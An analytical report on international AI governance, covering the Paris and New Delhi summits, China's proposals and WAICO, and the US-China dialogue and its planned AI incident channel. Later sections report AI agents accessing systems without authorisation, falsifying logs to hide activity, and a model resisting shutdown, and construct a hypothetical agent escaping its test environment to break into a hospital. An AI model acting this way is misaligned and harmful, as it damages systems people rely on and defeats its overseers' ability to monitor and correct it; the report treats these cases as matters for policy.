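France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. China signed the summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The official list of signatories has 57 countries, though many reports give 58 because the list includes Estonia twice.

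The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, energy use and international coordination. They praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But the statement does not mention biological weapons, loss of human control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

Britain objected partly because it considered the text too weak on security. A government minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), later wrote to a fellow peer that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).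 The two comments are compatible because Britain objected mostly to what the text left out.

Rivalry with China played a larger part in the American position. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that countries which bought cheap technology from authoritarian states would be "chaining" themselves to a master that wanted to seize their information infrastructure, DW reports. Analysts quoted by the state-run China Daily (2025) said that America's absence from the statement made China's own proposals for governing AI more relevant. China was among the majority that signed the statement, but Britain, where politicians had argued fifteen months earlier over whether to invite China to Bletchley, did not sign.

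### New Delhi: all three sign

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its New Delhi Declaration appeared on 21 February with 88 endorsers, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The number later rose to 91. The Indian government's list, published in Daily Excelsior's *Delhi declaration on AI impact adopted* (2026), includes China, the United States and Britain.

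One of the declaration's seven headings is "secure and trusted AI"; others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), the text also stresses respect for national sovereignty. That helps to explain how Washington, which rejects global control of AI, and Beijing, which wants governments to set global rules, could both endorse it without having to change any policy.

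| Text | China | US | UK | What the signatories agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks together and make their own policies on them |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Work towards outside tests of frontier models before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Support safety institutes and cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion |
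| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Work out thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Widen access to AI and make it open and sustainable |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperate voluntarily, mainly on access, growth and skills |

None of these texts is legally binding.

### From safety to development

The summits' focus moved away from safety, and their names changed accordingly. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The hosts in Seoul had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reports that discussions of risk were sidelined in Paris, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive turn from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

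The change made it easier for China to take part. At Bletchley, Wu had asked for a larger voice for developing countries and defended open models and every nation's right to use AI, but these were side issues at a summit about catastrophic risk. The Paris hosts made digital divides and open models central, so China could sign a text close to its own position without accepting foreign views on how to test its companies' models.

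This does not show that China weakened the texts. China did not host the Paris or New Delhi summit, and the Trump administration was no keener than Beijing on international safety rules. The French and Indian governments had their own reasons to stress investment and access. The signatures do suggest, however, that China is more comfortable with broad principles and development than with outside evaluation. The Bletchley Declaration is the only text signed by both China and the United States at these summits that is mainly about severe risks, and they signed it before anyone had proposed thresholds.

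The turn to development also did not make China the natural leader of the countries that wanted it. Many participants in New Delhi hoped to stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and India presented itself as a counterweight to both countries.

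## China's own proposals: the Global AI Governance Initiative and a world AI organisation

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General under agenda items that included information security and the treaty banning biological weapons (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

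China has built on the Initiative every July since. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI, in 2025 Beijing published an Action Plan, and in 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found a world AI organisation in Shanghai.

### What China asks of other states

The table compares two documents from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The Initiative contains eleven recommendations and the Action Plan thirteen, none of them binding.

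| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test AI according to its level of risk and keep it under human control | Agree on a safety framework, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses |
| Sovereignty | Obey the laws of countries that receive AI products, and do not use AI to interfere in their affairs | Respect sovereignty and differences in development |
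| Access to technology | Share knowledge and open-source AI, and do not obstruct other countries' development | Remove technology barriers, share data and help poorer countries build infrastructure |
| United Nations | Discuss a new institution to govern AI within the UN framework | Use the UN as the main channel and support its new panel and dialogue on AI |

The Action Plan is milder in tone than the Initiative. It omits the clause on interference and the attacks on "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", terms that fit American chip controls. It also replaces the statement that AI must always remain "under human control" with the vaguer word "controllability".

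The Action Plan is more practical on cooperation. One of its proposals is for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which a regulator in Brazil, for example, could accept the results of a Chinese test without repeating it. This would save a great deal of work for countries with few testers of their own, but its value would depend on the quality of the test. A regulator who relied on China's national standard would learn nothing about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

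Only one of the thirteen points is mainly about safety. Most of the others concern industry, infrastructure, data, energy and training. In July 2026, the planning agency and other departments issued a new cooperation plan with a similar balance. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

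The UN resolution of July 2024 is also mostly about access. It calls for helping developing countries with training and infrastructure, and for a non-discriminatory business environment, which would also suit Chinese companies under American restrictions. It covers only civilian AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, with American support. China had backed an American resolution on trustworthy AI that March, so each government could still support the other's text at that time. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc led by China and Russia, later welcomed the Chinese resolution and endorsed a central role for the UN, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

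### How far the organisation has come

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN in which each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances.

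Representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi had used the same three adjectives when addressing the Politburo a year earlier. An international agreement therefore now contains a Chinese domestic slogan, including the ambiguous word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

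The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* also lists South Africa. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, as the Business Times opinion article *Waico* points out. The agreement stayed open for signature until 31 July, the day Georgia signed, according to *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement* from Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists seven others that signed on 30 or 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania.

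By November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership and little more than a quarter of the number that co-sponsored China's resolution in 2024. Many governments evidently like what China says about access to AI but have not joined its organisation. Joining takes more than co-sponsoring a resolution, though, and some may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

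The organisation has done little so far. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to make the organisation operational, according to Yicai (2026). Russia has since accepted the agreement by government decree. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force, because the Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the starting date for both the agreement and the decree.

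The organisation's planned work is technical and educational. The RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Klerk adds joint research, education and the alignment of national strategies. Neither list includes inspections, compulsory tests or penalties, so a government gives up very little by joining.

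An organisation without formal authority can still have influence, as the Business Times article argues. That influence would most likely come through standards. If the Ethiopian government required the AI systems it bought to meet a standard that members had drafted in Shanghai, Chinese companies would probably meet it from the start, while an American company might have to adapt its product.

WAICO also differs from what China first proposed. In 2023 Beijing supported talks "within the United Nations framework" about a new institution, but Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as outside the UN system. The Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the agreement and records who has joined, as the UN Secretary-General does for many treaties. The current Secretary-General, António Guterres, does not seem to regard WAICO as a rival. He attended the signing and called the organisation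 a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reports that he also asked for mutually recognised standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. Such standards would be much more useful for safety than any of WAICO's published functions.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

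In resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for two new UN bodies on AI: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and review the scientific evidence in an annual report, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments and others, with the first two scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect companies.

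China supports both, and called for their "early operation" in the Action Plan a month before the resolution. The United States opposes global governance of AI, as the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections.

Kratsios's objection applies more to a world regulator than to a panel that only writes reports. But scientific reports can lead to regulation. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. An American official who wants to prevent an AI treaty has some reason to object at this early stage. By objecting, however, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, loses influence over a report that other governments will read anyway.

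Washington prefers to work with partners it has chosen. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. This must look to Beijing like one of the "exclusive groups" it condemned in 2023. WAICO is open in principle to any government, but no Western power has joined yet.

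### Whether China puts its own security above global safety

Critics accuse China of talking about shared risks while putting its own state's security first. Both concerns appear in the Initiative, in which China calls for respect for "national sovereignty" and opposes the use of AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs". China also calls AI governance "a common task" that affects humanity's future, and wants developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

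Read literally, these passages do not conflict. The first requires companies to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and the second is about propaganda and meddling. A difficulty arises when somebody has to check a dangerous model.

If foreign governments had evidence that a company in Hangzhou had trained an unreleased model that could help design a pathogen, the Initiative's passages on testing and control would imply that somebody should examine it, but the text does not specify who. The Initiative also calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so Beijing could refuse to admit foreign inspectors and still claim to be following its own proposal. Chinese officials could examine the model instead, but the Interim Measures do not require a review of unreleased models.

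None of the cooperation proposed in the Action Plan requires a government to let foreign officials into laboratories. Governments can warn each other of threats, plan for emergencies and accept each other's test results. These steps could reduce risks, but they depend on each government being honest about its own companies.

China's conduct gives the critics some support. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, although accepting the passage on outside evaluations would have been a much smaller concession than admitting foreign inspectors.

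The charge is less convincing if it means that China is unusual. The United States rejects international control of AI more openly than China does, and it would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine OpenAI's unreleased models. Both governments want the final say over what happens on their own territory. China differs mainly in that it also calls for global governance, which raises the question of how such governance would be enforced.

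Beijing has also applied its principles selectively. In his speech at the 2026 Shanghai conference, Xi opposed defining national security too broadly in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was presumably criticising American controls, but the same principle would also apply to any government, including his own, that refused outside checks on a model that could harm neighbouring countries.

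Three months later, Chinese ministries proposed export restrictions on the country's most capable models, partly on security grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, in which China calls for open-source AI and opposes barriers. The proposal shows that Beijing will limit access to AI when it sees a threat to its own security, even though access is the part of its message that developing countries like best. It does not show that China puts its own security above global safety, because keeping a dangerous model's weights off the internet would protect other countries too.

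### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In 2026, leaders of American AI companies called for frontier development to slow down. In September, Guo Jiakun responded to their warnings with a phrase from the Initiative, "equal emphasis on development and security", which leaves open whether China would support a slowdown.

The vagueness suits China. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could catch up, so Beijing has no reason to discourage an American slowdown. A pause for everyone would keep Chinese companies in second place, and would be awkward for a government that has told developing countries in the Initiative that all states have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

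The American objection to world regulation makes a joint slowdown even harder. A global regulator would affect American companies most, because they lead, and China would have a say in its decisions. One reply is that a slowdown could apply only above a high threshold of capability, so most companies would not notice it. Another is that it could rest on an agreement between the few countries with frontier developers, without a world regulator. But each of those countries would still need some way to check that the others were complying, and WAICO has no powers to do this.

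### Why China is making these proposals

Concern about severe risks is one possible motive. Before signing the Bletchley Declaration, China used the Initiative to call for human control of AI and warn of misuse by terrorists. TC260's Framework for Chinese companies covers the same dangers in much more detail, which suggests that the concern is not just for foreign audiences. But China's international proposals have not become more specific as official warnings at home have grown. WAICO's objectives include safe and trustworthy AI, according to RCC, though its main functions are standards, compatibility and open source. If risk were the main motive, one would expect at least a plan for common tests of dangerous capabilities.

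Another possible motive is access to chips. Xi announced the Initiative, which criticises disruption of the "global AI supply chain", in the same week that Washington tightened its export controls. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* likewise discusses WAICO's founding alongside new American controls, which Beijing describes as an attempt to keep technological dominance. This motive explains much of the language in China's proposals, but little about why China would create WAICO. The organisation can win China more support for its complaints about the controls, but it cannot supply the chips, because the most advanced chips and the machines that make them depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and no G7 or EU country signed at the launch.

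Influence in developing countries is a stronger explanation. Xinhua reports that Xi called the organisation a response to "the call of the Global South", and in November Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation with those countries. At the launch, according to Caixin Global, Xi also promised AI application centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, and 5,000 training places over five years. The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred developing countries, or fewer than ten each on average. Diplomatic attention and cheap open-weight models probably bring China more influence than the training places do.

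Countries that work with China on AI also have their own aims. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia, and Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Such governments may press China to deliver the technology it has promised, but they have less reason to press it on the safety of unreleased models.

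## Official talks between the US and China: Geneva in 2024 and the dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met for talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit.

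Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. In separate accounts of the talks, the White House said that the two sides had discussed how each country handled AI safety and risk, and that American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said that it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and had called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

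When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments discussed holding a second round at a suitable time. There is no public record of one, and neither government has explained why. The American election is a likely reason, because Chinese officials had little to gain from a forum that the next president might drop. The mismatch in Geneva probably contributed too. In November 2024 Biden and Xi reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, but they announced it at their own meeting, not through the AI talks.

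### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the subject, although it is unclear what he and Xi agreed about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with a general commitment to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) was hopeful and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. DigiChina's *Forum* was more cautious and discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

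In July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" that Xi and Trump had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, did not explain what the consensus was, and it may have been little more than a decision to keep talking.

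The mood in Washington before the visit was unfriendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several disputes from that period, including a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of advanced American AI.

The first AI talks of 2026 confirmed by both governments came just before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations that included AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Three days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue on AI" as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade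 consultations. The ministry evidently did not count the Geneva talks, presumably because they had a different format.

Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks, but Bessent and He, who negotiate tariffs, lead the 2026 dialogue. Neither runs CAISI or the CAC, the agencies that test AI models. Unlike Chhabra and Yang, however, they have direct access to their presidents and meet often. They can also discuss Chinese complaints about chips in the same negotiation, so those complaints need not dominate a meeting about safety. But a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could now delay a discussion of runaway AI agents.

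### What the leaders said in September

In public, Trump gave no hint that his Treasury secretary had proposed anything. Two days before receiving Xi at the White House, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he posted that AI would be a major topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China's position was the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice.

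Xi spoke differently a few hours later, saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep it under human control (*'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, The Business Times, 2026). He also told Trump that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026).

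Trump's claim about China's position was wrong about Xi's tone but partly right about policy. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that both governments initially attacked the American executives who wanted to restrain AI development. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win the AI race, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called the same warnings "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Each side suspected that a slowdown was a trick by the other. A warning system for accidents is easier to accept because it does not require either side to slow down.

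### The September texts compared

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both, and they are so similar that the two governments must have negotiated the wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
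| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Most of the differences between the two passages are small. The White House's wording implies that the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese wording is unclear about whether it still had to be set up. The American deadline would also have allowed a meeting in October. Neither passage defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

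The American and Chinese accounts differ on terminology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), the first bulletin on the agreement from the state news agency Xinhua, uses it. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which is polite but falls short of adopting it. In November Trump still maintained that Xi liked the term.

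This disagreement is mild and has not held up the talks, but it could cause trouble later. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than humans in almost every field, and nobody has shown that such a system exists. If a future American official read "SI incidents" in that sense, an ordinary AI agent that hacked a bank would not count. The White House seems to use "SI" to mean AI in general, so a one-line definition in both languages would remove the problem.

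### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November, a week before he left for China, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge.

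Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This goes a little further than his September remarks, since "coordination" implies joint action. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for a stable relationship. Neither account describes any progress on the incident channel.

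The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place, and no results are known. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing the agenda and list of participants through the trade consultations. No other outlet is known to have confirmed that date. The newspaper also said that Bessent and He had led the September round, but not who would lead the next one.

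Both governments planned a session for November, but as of early December neither is known to have reported an outcome. The Shenzhen summit does not appear to have been that session. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, but on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still described the next round as set for that month. If the session did not take place, the dialogue missed its first deadline and could easily lapse, as the Geneva talks did.

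### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is the most useful proposal either government has made for the dialogue. So far it is an American expectation, since China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes. There is some interest, at least in the Chinese press. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

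China's CAC can hold back a chatbot but does not require tests for severe risks. CAISI, in the US, has tests for those risks but cannot delay a release, so the two governments could learn from each other.

Much would depend on which practices the two countries exchanged. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could itself help someone make one, so neither side should share it. Tests of whether a model obeys an order to shut down are much safer to share, as are methods for detecting when a model recognises a test. For example, Fangcun AI found that a plain instruction to allow shutdown greatly reduced a DeepSeek model's resistance. That finding would be useful to an American tester and gives away nothing dangerous. The CAC could also explain how it compares a model's answers with and without its filters, which would reveal no company's secrets.

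Exchanging methods does not commit anyone to using them. A Chinese official could attend a CAISI presentation on cyberattack tests and still approve the next chatbot under the existing standard, and an American company could ignore what its government had learned about Chinese review. The exchange would do more good if each government then reported which tests its developers had run, even without the scores.

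### Trump's "joint guardrails"

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He said the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for a president who had long insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would work them out, or how they would apply to each country.

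The remark is a clear change from "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" eight weeks earlier, but it may not be a change of policy. Trump could have been giving a grander name to the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent described the same day. He could also have meant the incident channel, Bessent's plan to discuss testing, or something he and Xi had mentioned in passing. Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting contains Xi's line on human control but nothing about guardrails.

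In Shenzhen, on the same trip, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", according to VOA. He also had domestic reasons for concern, as a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Neither government has published a text, so the phrase "joint guardrails" shows only that Trump is willing to be seen agreeing with Xi on the subject. This helps American officials who want to negotiate, because they no longer have to contradict their president.

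### What an incident channel needs

Journalists have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments can already reach each other by telephone whenever they like. The harder problem is that they lack a shared understanding of when to call and what to do next.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before the US and China can warn each other about AI accidents, each needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

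The threshold for a warning is hard to set. Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, the incident would have required a warning under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under the standard Chan expects.

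A low threshold would produce many warnings, mostly about minor break-ins, and because each one is an embarrassing admission, officials would soon look for reasons not to send them. A high threshold avoids this but delays the warning until the damage is done and the victim already knows. Two levels would work better than one, with a routine notice between technical staff for unauthorised access and an urgent call for anything that endangers lives. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a third, higher level. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

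Triolo thinks that the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the obvious American candidate. The Chinese choice is harder, because the China AI Safety & Development Association works on the same subjects as foreign testers but has no power over companies, while the CAC has that power but deals mainly with content. Whoever is chosen must be free to answer without asking permission, because silence in a crisis looks hostile and makes the line worse than having none. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

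Secrecy matters as much as staffing. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning might describe an unrepaired software flaw, and the other government could use that description to break into any system with the same flaw. Companies also fear revealing how they train their models. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

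Finally, the two governments need a rule for what follows a warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Even a short rule would help. The receiving government might confirm within an hour that it had the message, and the sending government might say whether the AI system was still running and promise an update the next day.

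The channel suits accidents much better than attacks. Sisson distinguishes between unexpected behaviour during AI research and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and no government will use the channel to report its own cyberattack. The channel also suits closed models better than open ones. Bessent speaks of each government reporting serious incidents that involve its own models, but when a criminal downloads the weights of a Chinese model and runs them on a rented server outside China, the developer cannot see the misuse and Beijing has nothing to report. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his complaint about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, but China is least likely to give a warning in those cases.

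### What companies must already report

Chinese law requires victims of serious cyber incidents to report them quickly. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules address damage to networks in China. They do not clearly cover a Chinese developer whose agent damages a US network while the developer's own systems work normally. The Interim Measures require providers to report illegal content, but that duty does not extend to break-ins.

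American law gives organizations that suffer an incident more time to report it, and has begun to require reports from AI developers too. A hospital has up to 60 days to notify the federal health department of a breach that exposes the records of 500 or more patients. A 2022 federal law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report major cyber incidents, but this duty begins only when the detailed federal rule takes effect. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

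The Californian definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the Australian one, with no injuries and no known theft of patient records, would probably not qualify. The report also goes to a state office in California, not through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

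### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a company in San Francisco is training an AI agent to solve problems with medical records. One Sunday night the agent finds a gap in its test environment, reaches the open internet, and guesses the password of an account at a hospital in Chengdu. It alters some system settings to keep its access. The hospital's laboratory and appointment systems stop working, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

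The hospital's technicians are the first to notice. They see failing computers and a login from an American data centre, but have no evidence that an AI system is responsible, let alone that nobody ordered the intrusion. The hospital reports to the Chinese authorities within hours, as the law requires. Many officials would suspect an attack, because the break-in at the hospital came from abroad while their own minister of state security has been warning about advanced American models.

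The company may know nothing yet. When about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A similar delay in the Chengdu case would leave Beijing suspicious for a week without any word from Washington.

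This shows a flaw in the public descriptions of the channel. Bessent describes a way for each government to warn the other about its own models, but here the victim's government has the information first. The channel therefore needs to allow questions as well as warnings. Chinese staff should be able to send the time of the break-in and the server's address, and ask whether an American AI company was using that server. American staff would take the address to the data centre's owner and then to the company. The September texts neither require this nor set a deadline for a reply.

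Once the company discovers what its agent did, it must decide whom to tell. California requires it to report the incident if the diverted ambulances led to a patient's death, but the company cannot easily find out from San Francisco whether they did. It may reasonably conclude that no one was hurt and report nothing. If it does report, it may have up to 15 days, and the state office can pass the information to the federal government but does not have to. A responsible company would call Washington immediately. The process would then depend on the company's good judgment and on someone in Washington knowing which department handles the channel.

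Suppose the information does reach the right official by Wednesday. A hospital shutdown meets even Chan's demanding threshold, so the official sends a warning. Beijing will ask whether the agent is still active, what it changed, whether it left a way back in, and which password it used. The company can answer these questions without describing its training methods. The American government might hesitate to disclose the gap in the test environment if the same software protects other American systems. It could leave out that detail, because the hospital does not need it to make repairs.

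The last step is the hardest, because Beijing cannot tell whether Washington is telling the truth when it says the intrusion was an accident. An intelligence agency caught inside a hospital network would say the same thing. The company's logs would be the best evidence, but they come from the country under suspicion, and the agent may have tampered with them. An independent expert whom both sides trusted could examine them, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, though a Chinese official might not accept an American organisation in that role. Without such an arrangement, the warning may calm things down, or it may only confirm to suspicious officials where the attack came from.

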